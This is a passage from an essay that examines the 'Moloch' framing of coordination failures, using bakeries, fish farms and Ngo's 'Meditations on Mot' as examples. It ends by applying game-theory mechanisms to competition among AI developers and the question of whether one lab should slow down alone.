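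Using one name can also excuse people who deserve some blame. Alexander's garment maker would like to pay his workers more, but Nintil suspects that most real sweatshop owners don't care much about their workers. One test is how an owner responded to a law that forced him and all his rivals to improve their factories. An owner trapped by competition would welcome the law, while one who lobbied against it probably preferred things as they were.

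The name also gets people interested. Soon after the essay appeared, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested studying the idea under a more respectable title, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". That title would probably attract fewer readers. Even critics of the name "Moloch" accept that it works as a rallying cry.

A better argument for a broad name is that one mechanism can turn into another. Suppose five bakeries charge $5 for a loaf that costs $4 to make, including rent. One cuts its price to $4.50 to attract the others' customers, and the others follow. So far, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

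The cuts continue until bread sells for $3.90. Every bakery is losing money, but each has to pay rent for the rest of the year even if it closes, and each hopes the others will close first. The price war has become a war of attrition. Then the two bakeries with the least savings close, perhaps because they had paid their staff generously. This selection lowers the average baker's wage in the town even if the three survivors never cut anyone's pay.

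Someone who classified the price war only as a prisoner's dilemma might not expect the closures and might recommend a remedy too late. An enforced minimum price in the first week would have kept all five bakeries open, at the customers' expense. After the closures, the same rule would mainly protect the surviving bakeries.

But the three mechanisms, and what moves the bakers from one to the next, explain this sequence. The single name does not explain it, and is useful mainly as a reminder to look for other mechanisms after finding the first.

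### Mot, the god of missing technology

Wilberg considers *Meditations on Mot*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, perhaps the clearest argument against treating coordination failures as a god. In this dialogue between two friends, one blames most suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for our lack of technology. This friend blames Mot for incurable diseases and the absence of flying cars.

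The other friend objects that no single force is holding technology back. People start without technology, and inventing it is hard. The first friend agrees, and asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Moloch. People also start without courts, treaties and companies, and have to invent them. Ngo thinks the limited liability company did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine. He would keep using Moloch as a rallying cry but stop citing it as a cause.

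He also thinks Alexander's examples make coordination look too simple. In a prisoner's dilemma, the better outcome is obvious and the players only have to choose it. In real life, people have to build trust, agree on standards, balance competing interests and fix whatever goes wrong. They also have to protect the new institution from anyone who might hijack it, as dictators have done by appealing to the benefits of unity.

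Ngo's comparison works best for stag hunts. The wheel and the end of foot-binding in China were both hard to achieve, but people had little reason to give up the wheel once they had it, and Chinese families had no reason to start binding their daughters' feet again once they had stopped.

Describing Moloch as a simple lack of progress works less well for the fish farms. Each owner could still gain by switching off the filter, so cooperation can collapse even after somebody has invented the pact. The description fits selection even less, because selection can eliminate cooperation that is already widespread. If 99% of the rats groom their companions and meet at random, grooming still disappears.

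Wilberg makes a similar reply, suggesting that a force causes cooperators to decline in his model as literally as one causes an object to fall. But under the same equation, cooperators spread if they have the higher payoff, so it applies equally well to a world that is getting better.

Ngo's comparison understates how steady the pressure against cooperation can be. But the pressure on the fish farmer comes from money and the pressure on the rat comes from differences in survival, and removing one would not affect the other.

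### When the name replaces the analysis

A name this broad is easy to apply to things that aren't traps. Alexander does this when he sees Moloch in Las Vegas, a city he attributes to a quirk in how brains respond to rewards, along with uneven regulation and a few other accidents.

But he doesn't identify any group of competitors who have all given up something they would like back. The casino owners make money, and Nintil points out that many visitors enjoy themselves even when they lose. Gambling does ruin some people, but if that happens because they can't resist unpredictable rewards, it would still ruin them in a city with one casino and no competition. Ngo sees in the same city thousands of employees who work harder than they need to in order to keep their jobs.

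The name can also encourage fatalism. Anyone who believes that a single force causes arms races, pollution and cancer may conclude that only something equally powerful could stop it, as Alexander does when he proposes his Gardener. Ngo warns that blaming one enemy leads people to look for a single solution. The fishers of Alanya, however, needed only a lottery to allocate the best fishing spots.

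Competition doesn't always go to extremes, either. The Oxford researcher who wanted to study Moloch gave the example of political parties, which compete partly on image and partly on policy. If voters ignored policy, competition would push parties towards pure image. But if the most successful campaign is 80% image and 20% policy, competition pushes parties towards that mixture, and a party that dropped its policies would lose. Whether competition destroys something therefore depends on whether competitors can win without it.

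Another reader objected that rulers usually need supporters and sometimes win them by doing what those supporters think is right. On this view, the pursuit of power doesn't always work against people's values, and a theory that leaves this out is one-sided.

The fatalism matters most in a stag hunt because it can be self-fulfilling there, much as talk of an AI race can be. A hunter who reads that people in his position always betray one another may go after a hare for that reason alone.

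### Two conclusions about AI

The name makes it easier to conclude that replacing the people in charge of AI companies may not make AI much safer. In the earlier example of two developers who see a 20% risk of disaster, each does better by rushing. If one developer's board decides its chief executive is reckless and hires someone kinder, the new chief executive will still rush if they have the same beliefs about the risk and value winning as much.

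This conclusion holds for several mechanisms, so one can draw it without settling which is at work. It would also hold if careful companies lost their customers and closed, leaving the careless ones. Somebody who thinks of AI risk only in terms of bad people could easily miss it. But the name "Moloch" isn't essential here, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk leads to the same conclusion without implying that every structure works the same way.

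But the new chief executive would take care if they thought the risk was 50% and expected the rival to take care too. So who runs a company can matter a great deal when the game is a stag hunt or close to becoming one.

The name also makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that an AI developer achieves nothing by holding back alone, because a less scrupulous rival will take its place. Alexander's first summary seems to imply this, since competitors in it must copy the sacrifice or lose their place.

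That is a reasonable description of the grooming rats, which belong to a large population and can't respond to one another's plans. Leading AI developers, by contrast, are few, watch one another closely, and can change course within weeks. A developer that slows down may lose some of its lead, but it stays in business, as OpenAI did after pausing some of its training in 2026.

One developer's restraint can reduce the danger even if its rivals never slow down completely, as it did in Gan's model of three labs. If the race is a stag hunt, a pause that rivals can verify may give them a reason to pause too.

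Even so, holding back may not work. Rivals who think the risk is small may take the opportunity to get ahead, and a company that falls far enough behind could lose its influence over the others. A developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals believe about the risk and how quickly they would notice if it did.
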